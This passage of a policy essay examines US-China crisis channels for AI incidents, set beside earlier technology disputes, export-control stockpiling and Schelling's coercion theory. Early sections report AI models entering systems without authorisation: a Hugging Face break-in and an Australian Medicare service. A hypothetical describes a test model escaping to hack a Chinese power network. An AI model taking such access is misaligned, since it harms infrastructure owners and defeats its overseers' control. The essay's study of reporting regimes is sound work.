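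The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement. Their staff work around the clock and exchange short notifications in fixed formats, mostly about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees the fixed format as useful because officials would have to settle technical and organisational questions before a crisis. But the nuclear centres report on what governments do with their own weapons, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI, and the US government mostly relies on them to report problems voluntarily.

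Recent incidents suggest that this weakness is serious. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face discovered a break-in but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI disclosed that it was one of its models, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. Another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June. The government of Australia, a close American ally, did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A channel between Washington and Beijing could not have carried a warning about either incident before OpenAI told the government.

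It is also unclear who should answer the line. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single body that can test models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI diplomacy but does not run the country's cyber defences. In the United States, several departments share responsibility for the subject, and the Treasury negotiated the channel. If a call came outside working hours, a Treasury duty officer would need to reach the company, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

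The US-Soviet hotline of 1963, which Lawfare has discussed as a precedent for AI, gave leaders a faster way to send messages but did not specify which events they had to report. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents may be a better precedent for a reporting threshold. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They also promised to report interference with their missile warning systems. The duty depended on what had happened and what it might lead to, so neither government had to find the cause before reporting. An AI threshold could similarly require a government to send an alert whenever a system under its jurisdiction had entered the other country's critical infrastructure or military networks without authorisation, even if engineers did not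 yet know why.

### A hypothetical intrusion

Suppose an American company is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model and has mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The model breaks into the control network of a power company in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan. The same cables carry traffic for a local air defence unit. On Saturday morning, which is Friday evening in Washington, Chinese engineers notice the intruder and trace it to rented servers in Virginia. The American government does not yet know about the intrusion.

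The Chinese officials have to decide whether the intrusion is the start of an attack. Suppose they put the chance that Washington ordered it at 60%. They ask through the channel, and three hours later the American duty officer replies that the United States did not order the intrusion and is looking into it. The reply barely changes their estimate, because Washington would nearly always deny ordering the intrusion, even if it had. If a government that ordered it would deny it 95% of the time, and one that did not would always deny it, the estimate falls only from 60% to 59%.

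Now suppose that the company had noticed the problem within minutes and told Washington, and that the American government had sent an alert before anyone in China asked. The alert lists the servers, names the network the model has entered and gives the time at which the company shut it down. A government that had ordered the attack would rarely give away this much. Say it would do so 5% of the time, whereas an innocent government would manage it half the time. The chance that the intrusion was deliberate is then

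(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.13

The estimate falls from 60% to 13%. These numbers are made up, but the large difference between a denial and a detailed early alert does not depend on the exact values. Chinese engineers can also check the alert against their own records and see whether the intruder disappears at the stated time.

If an incident channel works, Chinese officials have more reason to suspect that an incident was deliberate when Washington sends no alert. If they expect an alert in half of all accidents and none comes, their estimate of the chance that the incident was deliberate rises from 60% to 74%. If American companies are slow to report and Washington can send an alert in only one accident out of ten, the estimate should rise only to 61%. Beijing would be making a dangerous mistake if it wrongly believed that Washington closely monitored American laboratories.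 Before the channel opens, each government should tell the other which companies have to report incidents to it and how quickly.

The alert would be useful even if nobody in Beijing replied. The unanswered calls of 2022 and 2023 were requests for a conversation, which a Chinese officer could not have without instructions. A written alert only has to reach someone who will read it. Christian Ruhl, a global risks researcher whom Freeman and McFarland cite, has proposed a text link on which an officer can acknowledge a message without answering it. A Chinese duty officer could probably acknowledge the alert without asking the leadership, and Washington would then know it had arrived.

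The opposite case looks less promising, because if a Chinese model broke into an American power grid, the officials who found out first would have to report an embarrassing failure to their superiors and wait for permission to tell a foreign government. That would resemble the balloon incident more than the 2020 call. The American response could also be severe. Al-Sayed points out that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open the use of nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which might include cyberattacks.

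### Proposals for confidence-building measures

Lonergan treats the AI Dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate without limiting what either may build. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who would go further and seek agreements that place some constraints on AI development in both countries. It contrasts this with industry analyst Paul Triolo's idea of a mechanism for managing crises. Limits on development would require much more verification, so crisis management is probably the more realistic place to start.

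Two participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published detailed proposals in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI that attacks nuclear command systems on its own and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents. According to AsiaOne, he also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same term for different levels of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed these ideas.

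The definition would be a good subject for a doctrine exchange. Officers could take ten hypothetical cases, such as a drone that loses contact with its operator or a defensive program that traces an intruder back to a foreign server, and say in each case whether their rules require a human decision. The two militaries would learn more from the answers than from another general statement, including where they disagree, though officials would still have to take the answers largely on trust.

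The Center for American Progress proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, together with an agreed definition of a genuine security threat from advanced AI. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had earlier suggested, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), an agreement for autonomous vehicles modelled on the one for incidents at sea. This seems the most promising proposal for a notification regime. Rules could set how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship and what signal it must show, and a sailor could film any violation without knowing about the boat's software. Such rules would not help with AI that works inside a headquarters or a computer network.

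### Objections from secrecy and verification

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while US law would force American companies to comply. This is a strong objection to limits that nobody can verify, but a weaker one to alerts. The United States gives up no capability by receiving an alert, and if China sent none, Washington would know no less than it does now.

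A government could also undermine the channel by ordering a cyberattack and then reporting it as an accident to avoid retaliation. In the Fujian example, if a guilty government would send a detailed alert 40% of the time instead of 5%, the alert would reduce the estimate only from 60% to 55%. To make the excuse less attractive, the two governments could agree that the sender must stop the system at once, help to repair the damage and hand over its records, whatever the cause. A real attacker would then lose most of what the attack had gained.

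Secrecy is a harder obstacle to overcome. An alert about the Fujian intrusion would reveal to Beijing that an unreleased American model can break into a protected power network, and would show Chinese engineers where their defences had failed. Intelligence officials in Washington might prefer to stay silent and hope that nobody noticed. Doctrine exchanges have a similar problem, because an officer who explains exactly when a human must approve an action also tells an enemy which decisions to delay or overload. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, argues that Beijing values secrecy highly and puts its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relies partly on hiding them.

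These objections apply most strongly to exchanges about how systems work. Alerts and rules of behaviour require less disclosure, and the other side can check them against its own computer records or film. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has met since 2019, including during several periods when official military contacts stopped. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's persistence to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. However, the dialogue's participants control no weapons and cannot say what either military will do.

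## Evidence from earlier technology disputes

Officials who control policy have used talks to settle technology disputes before. Japan and South Korea did so over chip materials between 2019 and 2023, the United States and Japan over semiconductors between 1986 and 1991, and the United States and China over commercial hacking in 2015. Enough time has passed to see whether governments did what the talks had led others to expect, although it is often hard to tell whether the talks were the reason.

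### Japan and South Korea, 2019–23

In July 2019 Japan began to require individual export permits for three materials that South Korean companies need to make chips and displays: photoresist, high-purity hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. In August it took South Korea off its list of preferred countries, where exports face lighter screening. Japan's economy ministry (METI) said that South Korea's controls on goods with military uses were too weak, and that the two governments had not held their regular export control talks for more than three years.

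Seoul suspected that the controls were retaliation for a court ruling. In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans who had been forced to work for them during the Second World War. Tokyo denied this motive, but its industry minister also brought up the labour dispute when he explained the controls.

In 2019, South Korean chipmakers could read Japan's new export rule but not predict how officials would apply it. Japan approved exports of photoresist and polyimide that year. For liquid hydrogen fluoride, it demanded documents that it normally required for countries under a UN arms embargo, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. Stella Chemifa, a large producer, got permission to export it that November, but its main competitor, Morita Chemical, had to wait longer.

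The two ministries resumed their talks in December 2019 and met again in March 2020. A few days after the December meeting, Japan slightly relaxed its licensing of photoresist, though the two countries' leaders were also about to meet. In May 2020 South Korea announced that it had met all of Japan's conditions, including a stronger legal basis for its controls and more staff to run them. Moon reports in *Japan, Reveal Solutions for 3 Major Regulatory Items and Whitelist* that Seoul asked for an answer by the end of the month. Japan kept the controls, Seoul revived its WTO complaint, and the talks lapsed again.

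The talks resumed in March 2023 because of a decision about the wartime labourers. On 6 March South Korea's government announced that a Korean foundation would pay the plaintiffs instead of the Japanese companies. The same day it paused the WTO case, and the two governments agreed to negotiate a return to the situation before July 2019, as Asia Economy's *Negotiations on Lifting Korea-Japan Export Restrictions* reported. Officials met from 14 to 16 March. On the last day President Yoon Suk-yeol met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo, and METI said it would restore the old bulk licences, which in principle cover repeated shipments for up to three years. *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the withdrawal of the WTO complaint as Seoul's side of the exchange. In July Japan put South Korea back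 on its list of preferred countries.

Japan's official account was that the talks had worked. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) says the ministry reviewed South Korea's export control staff, rules and practice, and found that they had improved. But South Korea had announced the main improvements almost three years earlier, and Japan did not respond until ten days after the labour announcement. The political settlement explains this timing much better than the talks do. The connection was obvious enough that a reporter asked Japan's industry minister about it the next morning, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Chip-Linked Export Controls against S. Korea* (2023) mentions both the resumed talks and the improving relationship.

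The talks probably still helped. Japan had always presented the controls as a technical matter, and a technical review let it remove them without admitting that they had any other purpose. The review took only three days because Seoul had already done the work. But the talks were a poor basis for forecasting Japanese policy. An analyst who followed only the export control meetings would have expected Japan to ease the controls in the summer of 2020, whereas one who followed the labour dispute would have expected it to wait.

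In July 2023 the Japanese and South Korean ministries signed a memorandum that addresses Japan's original complaint about lapsed talks. According to METI, they promised to keep meeting and to hold talks "without delay" if either discovers a problem. The published summary does not mention a duty to give notice of new controls, so Japan could presumably still surprise South Korea as it did in 2019.

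### The United States and Japan, 1986–91

In the mid-1980s American chipmakers could not tell whether Japan would ever buy many of their products. In 1984 they had 83% of chip sales in the United States and 55% in Europe, but only 11% in Japan. Their trade association took the low share in Japan as evidence of hidden barriers, since Japan had formally opened its market in 1975. In *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, Irwin (1996) points out that the figures also fit a simpler explanation: American producers dominated their home market, Japanese producers dominated theirs, and the two competed elsewhere.

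The Americans also accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. By 1986 the United States was about to impose heavy duties on Japanese memory chips, and Japan negotiated to avoid them. In an agreement that July, the United States suspended its dumping cases and Japan promised to prevent dumping in the United States and other countries.

The promise about dumping was precise, at least for sales to the United States. Japanese companies reported 35 kinds of data on their costs and prices, which the US Commerce Department used every quarter to calculate a minimum price for each company's chips, equal to its average cost plus 8% profit (Bartl, 1992, *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*).

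The promise about access to Japan's market was in a side letter, which the two governments kept secret at Tokyo's insistence. In *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would rise to "at least slightly above 20 percent" within five years. The government added that it "considers that this can be realized and welcomes its realization". The next sentence made the result depend on competition and on the efforts of sellers, buyers and both governments.

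Washington maintained that Japan had guaranteed the 20%, while Japan said it had only agreed to support an American goal. The wording fits the Japanese reading better, because welcoming an outcome is not the same as promising to bring it about. But it is hard to see why Tokyo would want to hide a letter that committed it to nothing. Each government had probably accepted language it could defend at home, and because the letter was secret, nobody outside the negotiations could point out the ambiguity.

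Even Americans disagreed about what they had obtained from Japan in the semiconductor agreement. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing in March 1991, Senator Max Baucus spoke of a "20-percent import target set in the agreement". The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* denied that the agreement guaranteed foreign companies any share of the Japanese market.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), METI's predecessor, also had limited power to keep either promise. It told chipmakers to cut production and urged electronics companies to buy foreign chips, but it could not legally force them to. Irwin writes that American negotiators had not seen this as a major concern. When companies were slow to comply, officials in Washington thought MITI was stalling. This resembles the involuntary defection that Putnam described, except that the obstacle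 was private companies rather than a legislature.

In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese imports, including computers and television sets. The tariffs on $135 million of these imports were a penalty for dumping, and the rest were a penalty for the lack of market access. The United States lifted the dumping tariffs within about seven months, once it was satisfied that the dumping had stopped, but kept the market-access tariffs for four years.

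American officials could check prices against the quarterly minimums, so Japanese companies knew what they had to do to get the tariffs removed. But on market access, the United States punished Japan less than a year into a five-year period, and the side letter contained no interim targets that could have shown whether Japan was behind. Because of the letter, the two governments were now arguing about whether Japan had broken its word as well as whether its market was closed.

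The United States and Japan could not agree on the foreign share of Japan's chip market because their 1986 semiconductor agreement did not say how to calculate it. In 1991 Japan put the share at 19% and the United States put it at 13%, Tech Monitor reported. Japan's figure included chips that IBM shipped to its own Japanese subsidiary, which the American figure excluded. By Japan's count, foreign companies had almost reached the 20% target, but by the American count they had come less than halfway to it from their starting share of about 8.5%.

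Precise promises also had drawbacks. American computer makers, whom nobody had consulted, paid much more for memory chips, partly because MITI had ordered production cuts just before demand recovered. European governments feared a cartel and complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. In 1988 a GATT panel found that MITI's guidance to exporters broke the rules even though compliance was formally voluntary, because companies had strong incentives to follow it. The panel also found that delays of up to three months in processing export licences counted as a trade restriction. Both findings would help a government challenging China's informal guidance on chips or its slow licensing of rare earths, although the problems of proof and national security exceptions would remain.

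The two governments signed a new agreement in June 1991. Japan accepted a public reference to the 20% figure, and the United States dropped the remaining tariffs. The text stated that the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor", and moved the date for reaching it to the end of 1992. Dryden (1992), in *The Quiet Renewal of the Japan Chip Pact*, explains that the American negotiator, Linn Williams, made market share one of several measures of access. Others included whether Japanese companies were forming lasting relationships with foreign suppliers. The negotiators also agreed on how to calculate market share.

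This promise was weaker than the one Washington thought it had in 1986, but clearer. Japan could no longer be surprised by the claim that it had guaranteed a result, and American companies knew they had no guarantee. The text still did not specify what Washington would do if the share stayed low.

Almost everyone expected foreign companies to miss the target, but their share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. Irwin attributes this mainly to MITI's pressure on buyers and to American companies' larger presence in Japan, and finds little evidence that it resulted from a shift in Japanese demand towards American specialities. The better wording was not the only cause, since the share had already been rising for several years and Japanese companies remembered the 1987 tariffs. Without the threat of new tariffs, MITI might not have pressed them so hard.

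### The United States and China, 2015

For years before 2015, American companies lost trade secrets to Chinese hackers and could not tell whether Beijing would ever stop them. American officials accepted that governments spy on one another for security, but complained that China also stole from companies to help Chinese companies compete. China denied this and pointed to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance.

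Washington put pressure on Beijing before getting a promise from it. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, and in April 2015 President Barack Obama authorised sanctions on those who profited from such hacking. Late that summer, press reports suggested that sanctions were close and might spoil Xi Jinping's state visit. Beijing then sent a senior party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

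On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" intended to give companies a competitive advantage. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) also describes a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year, and a hotline for problems that lower-level officials could not resolve. Officials in the dialogue would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cyber incidents, but they did not have to judge whether either government was still stealing trade secrets.

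The main public evidence on compliance comes from the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 affected organisations in the United States. Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 from the autumn of 2015. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that executives and government advisers had told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word.

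But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. If the monthly count had already fallen from about 65 to 10 by the time the presidents met, a drop of about 85%, the pledge could not have reduced it much further. FireEye attributes the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against officials who used state resources for private gain, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from Washington.

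The pledge may still have had an effect. NDTV reported that the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, in the run-up to the agreement. Beijing may have restrained its hackers because it was about to make a promise, or because it wanted the summit to go well and would have restrained them even without a pledge. The pledge may also have helped to keep the number low afterwards. FireEye's figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

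FireEye's figures also count break-ins of all kinds, whereas the presidents' pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage, so China could have kept the pledge while continuing to spy on defence companies. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected files from an American technology company on navigation software that could have military or commercial uses, and FireEye could not know who would receive them. It also could not see every attack, because most of its data came from its own customers.

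By 2018 the optimism about the agreement had gone. *China backed off from hacking U.S. companies* (Johnson, 2018) reported that security researchers were again seeing Chinese state hackers in companies working on robotics, biomedicine and AI. William Evanina, the head of US counterintelligence, said the agreement had produced a "lull" but had not stopped the theft (Defense One, 2018). That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of what it had agreed to.

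Segal and Laskai offer two explanations in *A New Old Threat* for why Beijing did not keep its pledge on hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pledge to win credit for already moving the work from the army to more skilful hackers in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have meant to comply, then lost interest once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Attacks on American companies fell in 2015, but attacks on other countries increased, particularly in Southeast Asia. That suggests Beijing's restraint depended on its relationship with Washington.

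How useful the pledge was for forecasting depends on which explanation is right. If Beijing was only changing its methods, the pledge made American forecasts worse, because companies that believed it would have relaxed their defences while hackers were becoming harder to detect. If hacking depended on relations between the two countries, the pledge was a fairly good guide until 2017, and an analyst could have predicted the return of hacking from the trade dispute. The evidence does not clearly favour either explanation, and both could be partly true.

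The dialogue met three times before Obama left office. The Trump administration held one meeting of a successor dialogue in October 2017 and seems not to have held another. The end of these meetings is unlikely to have caused the new intrusions, since researchers had already begun to report some of them by then. But Washington lost a regular opportunity to present evidence to the ministries in charge.

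### Comparing the three disputes

| | Japan and South Korea | United States and Japan | United States and China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity of the promise | Conditions for easing controls, with Japan as sole judge | Precise on prices, ambiguous on market share until 1991 | Clear in principle, but dependent on the thief's intent |
| Means of checking | Licences and shipments | Company data and sales figures, with no agreed formula for market share at first | Private security companies and intelligence services |
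| Relationship | Both American allies, divided over history | Allies | Rivals |
| Political backing | Weak until March 2023, then strong from both leaders | Strong pressure from Washington, limited control in Tokyo | Strong from both presidents in 2015, weak after 2017 |
| Result | Normal treatment after four years | Tariffs in 1987, target reached in late 1992 | Fewer detected break-ins, then a return |

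Clear promises and good checks mainly helped the two sides agree on what had happened. Price data let Washington and Tokyo resolve the dumping dispute in months, but they argued about market share for years because they had no common figure. But clarity did not ensure that a government would act. South Korea's reforms were easy to verify, yet Japan ignored them until the leaders had settled a separate matter.

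Political backing fits the timing of all three cases better. Policy changed when leaders had a strong reason to want it changed, whether that was a labour settlement, a tariff or a state visit. This casts doubt on the view that regular meetings of officials make policy more predictable, since a leader's priorities can change faster than officials can report them at meetings. But this conclusion rests on only three cases, and political backing is easy to find in hindsight.

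Two of the three pairs were security partners, so their successes are a poor guide to relations between rivals. Japan depended on the United States for its defence and sold much of its output there, so Reagan could impose tariffs with little fear of retaliation. By contrast, Beijing announced its rare-earth controls ten days after Washington tightened its controls on Chinese companies in September 2025. Japan and South Korea were both worried about North Korea, and their common ally, the United States, wanted them to reconcile. No third country has similar influence over both Washington and Beijing.

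The failures apply more readily to talks between rivals. Allies who shared their companies' cost data spent five years disputing what "expectation" meant, so rivals should expect at least as much trouble with the undefined "minimum guardrails" that Trump described in Shenzhen. Negotiators also have limited power over companies. MITI could not make private companies buy American chips, and American officials cannot easily make AI companies report incidents on time.

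The cyber pledge between the United States and China is the closest precedent for an agreement on AI, because both concern software that outsiders cannot easily inspect, and private companies see much of the evidence first. The pledge's weak point is that a violation depends on intent. To show that China had broken it, the United States had to prove who carried out an intrusion, that the Chinese government knew about it, and that its purpose was commercial. A promise to report any intrusion by an AI system, whatever its purpose, would remove the need to prove the purpose.

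### When talks take place

Rival governments often hold talks when both already want calm, and calm periods produce fewer policy surprises whether or not anyone talks. A simple comparison of periods with and without talks will therefore tend to overstate how much talks improve predictability.

Talks can appear to prevent surprise export controls even when they have no effect, if governments hold them mostly when relations are calm. Suppose that two governments spend 50 months wanting calm, with a 10% chance of a surprise control each month, and 50 months in a quarrel, with a 40% chance. They hold talks in 40 of the calm months and 10 of the quarrelsome ones, and the talks don't change these chances. There will be about 8 surprises in the 50 months with talks (40 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.4), a rate of 16%, and about 17 in the 50 months without (10 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.4), a rate of 34%. Talks would appear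 to roughly halve the risk. Comparing calm months only with other calm months would remove this bias, but researchers would need a measure of calm that did not depend on whether the governments were meeting.

The leaders' settlement produced both the Japanese and South Korean talks of March 2023 and the end of the export controls, so this case is weak evidence that talks themselves have an effect. The meetings of December 2019 and March 2020 are a better test, because the two governments held them while the labour dispute was unresolved. Little followed except a small change to photoresist licensing. That suggests the talks had a weak effect, although the pandemic may have cut them short.

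Selection can also work in the other direction. Governments sometimes negotiate because a dispute has become dangerous or expensive, as they did when duties were imminent in 1986 and sanctions in 2015. Disputes at their worst often ease somewhat on their own, so an observer may credit the talks with an improvement that would have happened anyway. If the dispute continues, the talks look useless even when they have prevented something worse.

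The cases people remember are also a biased sample. These three cases, like China's disputes with Washington over wireless encryption, procurement and bank technology, became famous because ministers or presidents intervened. If a mid-level official explains a draft rule and the other government decides not to retaliate, there may be nothing to write about. Studies of well-known disputes will miss such successes, as well as the many meetings at which nobody learned anything.

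Meetings on a fixed schedule provide better evidence if governments keep to the schedule when relations are bad. The annual naval reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the cyber dialogue ended after a change of president. Interruptions for unrelated reasons, such as an illness or a government shutdown, would be even more useful because the missed meeting would not reflect either government's intentions. Researchers could use these cases only if they knew when officials had planned to meet and why they did not.

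## The costs of being predictable

A government may not want regular talks to make its policy easier to predict. A rival that knows an export control is coming can buy what it needs beforehand, and a rival that knows how the government will respond to provocations can work out which ones are safe. Critics in Washington also worry that officials who meet their Chinese counterparts regularly will start to treat export controls as something to trade away.

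### Stockpiling

Chinese companies often rush to import goods before a control takes effect. Japan issued its final restrictions on chipmaking equipment in May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. In June, China imported $804 million worth of chipmaking equipment from Japan, 41.6% more than in May, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. That was 10.5% less than in June 2022, so the rush was modest.

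The Dutch case is more striking. At the end of June 2023, the Netherlands announced that from September the Dutch company ASML would need a licence to export some of its lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML could keep delivering under existing licences until the end of the year. Xinmei Shen found that China had imported $2.58 billion worth of Dutch lithography machines by July, more than the $2.36 billion ASML had projected for the whole year. In the third quarter, China's imports of lithography equipment rose nearly fourfold and its imports of all chipmaking equipment rose 93%, TechNode (2023) reported. Equipment imports reached $4.3 billion in October, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, according to Cao's *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders*.

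Stockpiling probably doesn't explain all of this, because Chinese companies were also building factories for ordinary chips. The size of the increase also depends on the comparison year. Mobile World Live reports equipment imports of $25.9 billion for the first seven months of 2024, 44% more than in the same months of 2023 but only 20% more than in 2022.

Chinese companies have stockpiled chips and memory when they expected new export controls. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's largest internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. A year later Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. The United States restricted exports of it to China that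 December.

Much of this buying began before any government had given notice. Chipmaking machines take six months to a year to arrive, so companies must have ordered many of those delivered in autumn 2023 before the Dutch and Japanese rules were final. Early that year, a person quoted by the South China Morning Post said fear of further restrictions was partly behind unusually large orders, although Tokyo had not officially started the process. More recently, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC bought enough ASML machines for about three years of expansion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (Dexter, 2026).

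Secrecy does not prevent stockpiling and may even encourage it, because buyers who don't know that only one type of machine is at risk have reason to stockpile several.

Stocks of machines are also less secure than stocks of chips. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) covers a report that China has 343 immersion lithography machines, the most advanced type it can still buy. "Stockpiled" may be the wrong word, since *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an article by a pseudonymous specialist, puts the number in operation at about 350. These machines need parts and servicing from ASML. The MATCH Act, a proposal attached to the US Senate's defence bill, would ban further sales to China and, in the Senate version, end the servicing too. A company that had bought three years' worth of machines could then have trouble keeping them running.

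### What 90 days of notice gives away

Suppose a Chinese company buys 10,000 chips a month and uses them all. Washington plans to ban these sales from 1 October and warns Beijing 90 days ahead. Beijing passes the warning on, and the company doubles its purchases. By 1 October it has 30,000 spare chips, enough for three months at its usual rate, so the warning delays the shortage from October to January.

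In general,

months of supply gained = (m − 1) × n

where m is purchases during the notice period as a multiple of the usual rate, and n is the number of months of notice. Doubling purchases for three months gives (2 − 1) × 3 = 3. If the seller can produce only 20% more than usual, the gain is 0.6 months, or about 18 days. Machines that take a year to deliver are closer to this second case. Notice costs more if Washington has the ban ready in July and postpones it in order to give notice. The company then gets three months of legal purchases as well as three months of stock, and the shortage comes six months later than it could have.

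A three-month delay is only 5% of a five-year ban. Whether it matters depends largely on how quickly AI is advancing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a camp that thinks the United States has limited time, perhaps months, to use its lead in computing power before AI systems can build their own successors. If that camp is right, the delay could be very harmful. If progress is more gradual, the delay is probably worth accepting to avoid a trade war.

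The example also assumes that Beijing tells the company. In the Japanese and Dutch cases, buyers did not need a diplomatic warning because they had a published date. A private warning adds to stockpiling only if it reaches companies before the news does or makes them more certain of what they have heard.

The US government has sometimes shortened the notice period it had published for new rules. Nvidia (2023) told investors on 17 October 2023 that that month's chip rules would take effect after 30 days. Six days later, the government told the company that they applied immediately to data-centre chips such as the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) took this from Nvidia's own filing, so there is little reason to doubt it.

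BIS declined to comment, but stockpiling is the most likely reason. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had been trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the rules took effect, and that about $5 billion of Chinese orders were at risk. Nvidia expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because it had plenty of other customers.

The order probably kept a large number of chips out of China. It also made published dates less believable. BIS had already sent Nvidia and others early letters in 2022, so a buyer who sees a 30-day period in the next rule has reason to expect it to be cut short and to start buying on the first day or earlier.

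### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how a government could credibly threaten something that would be disastrous for itself. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe because nobody would want to carry it out. But a government can credibly threaten to start a confrontation that might get out of control, since it would be accepting only a small chance of disaster. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance."

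The same reasoning applies to trade. Suppose Washington wants Beijing to drop a new rare-earth control. The control is worth 10 to Beijing, and its removal is worth 10 to Washington. A complete break in trade would cost Beijing 200 and Washington 150. Washington would not accept a certain loss of 150 to gain 10, so Beijing can ignore a threat to break off trade. But a quarrel with a 6% chance of ending in a break would cost Beijing 12 on average (0.06 × 200), more than the control is worth, and Washington 9 (0.06 × 150), less than it hopes to gain. Washington can therefore credibly start the quarrel, and Beijing should give way. With these numbers, the threat works only if the risk is between 5% and about 6.7%, and neither government could estimate the risk that precisely.

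Schelling's argument supports leaving the outcome uncertain, but not the whole policy. The rival has to know what started the dispute and what would end it. If Beijing thought Washington would impose more controls no matter what China did, Beijing would gain nothing by dropping the rare-earth control. American policy on Taiwan comes close to what Schelling's argument requires. Washington does not say whether it would fight if China attacked, but Beijing knows that an attack would force that decision.

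According to the "madman" theory, a leader who seems irrational can make extreme threats believable. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, discussed the idea in a 1959 lecture. H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, wrote in his memoirs that the name came from Nixon. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that an alarmed Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to make peace. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, who reconstructed the episode in 2003, found no sign that it worked. Asked in 2024 whether he would use force against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, Donald Trump said he would not have to, because Xi Jinping respected him and knew he was crazy.

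Most of the evidence is unfavourable to unpredictability. The political scientist Roseanne McManus used news reports to identify leaders with a reputation for madness, then compared their records in disputes. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, she finds that such a reputation generally makes it harder to deter challenges. Once a crisis has begun, it sometimes hurts and sometimes helps. In an earlier article, she argues that the most useful reputation is for extreme preferences about the particular issue in dispute. A leader who is fanatical about one issue is easy to predict on it, so this is hardly a reputation for unpredictability.

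Joshua Schwartz is somewhat more favourable to seeming mad. In five survey experiments, he found that it gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but did the leader significant political harm at home. The size of the advantage is uncertain because survey respondents may not react as foreign ministries would.

None of these studies is about export controls, and the theory seems to fit such controls poorly. A threat has to be believed only once, but a government that wants Beijing to keep approving magnet shipments must convince it month after month that cooperation will be rewarded. Washington gave Beijing reason to doubt this when it issued the affiliates rule two weeks after the Madrid talks.

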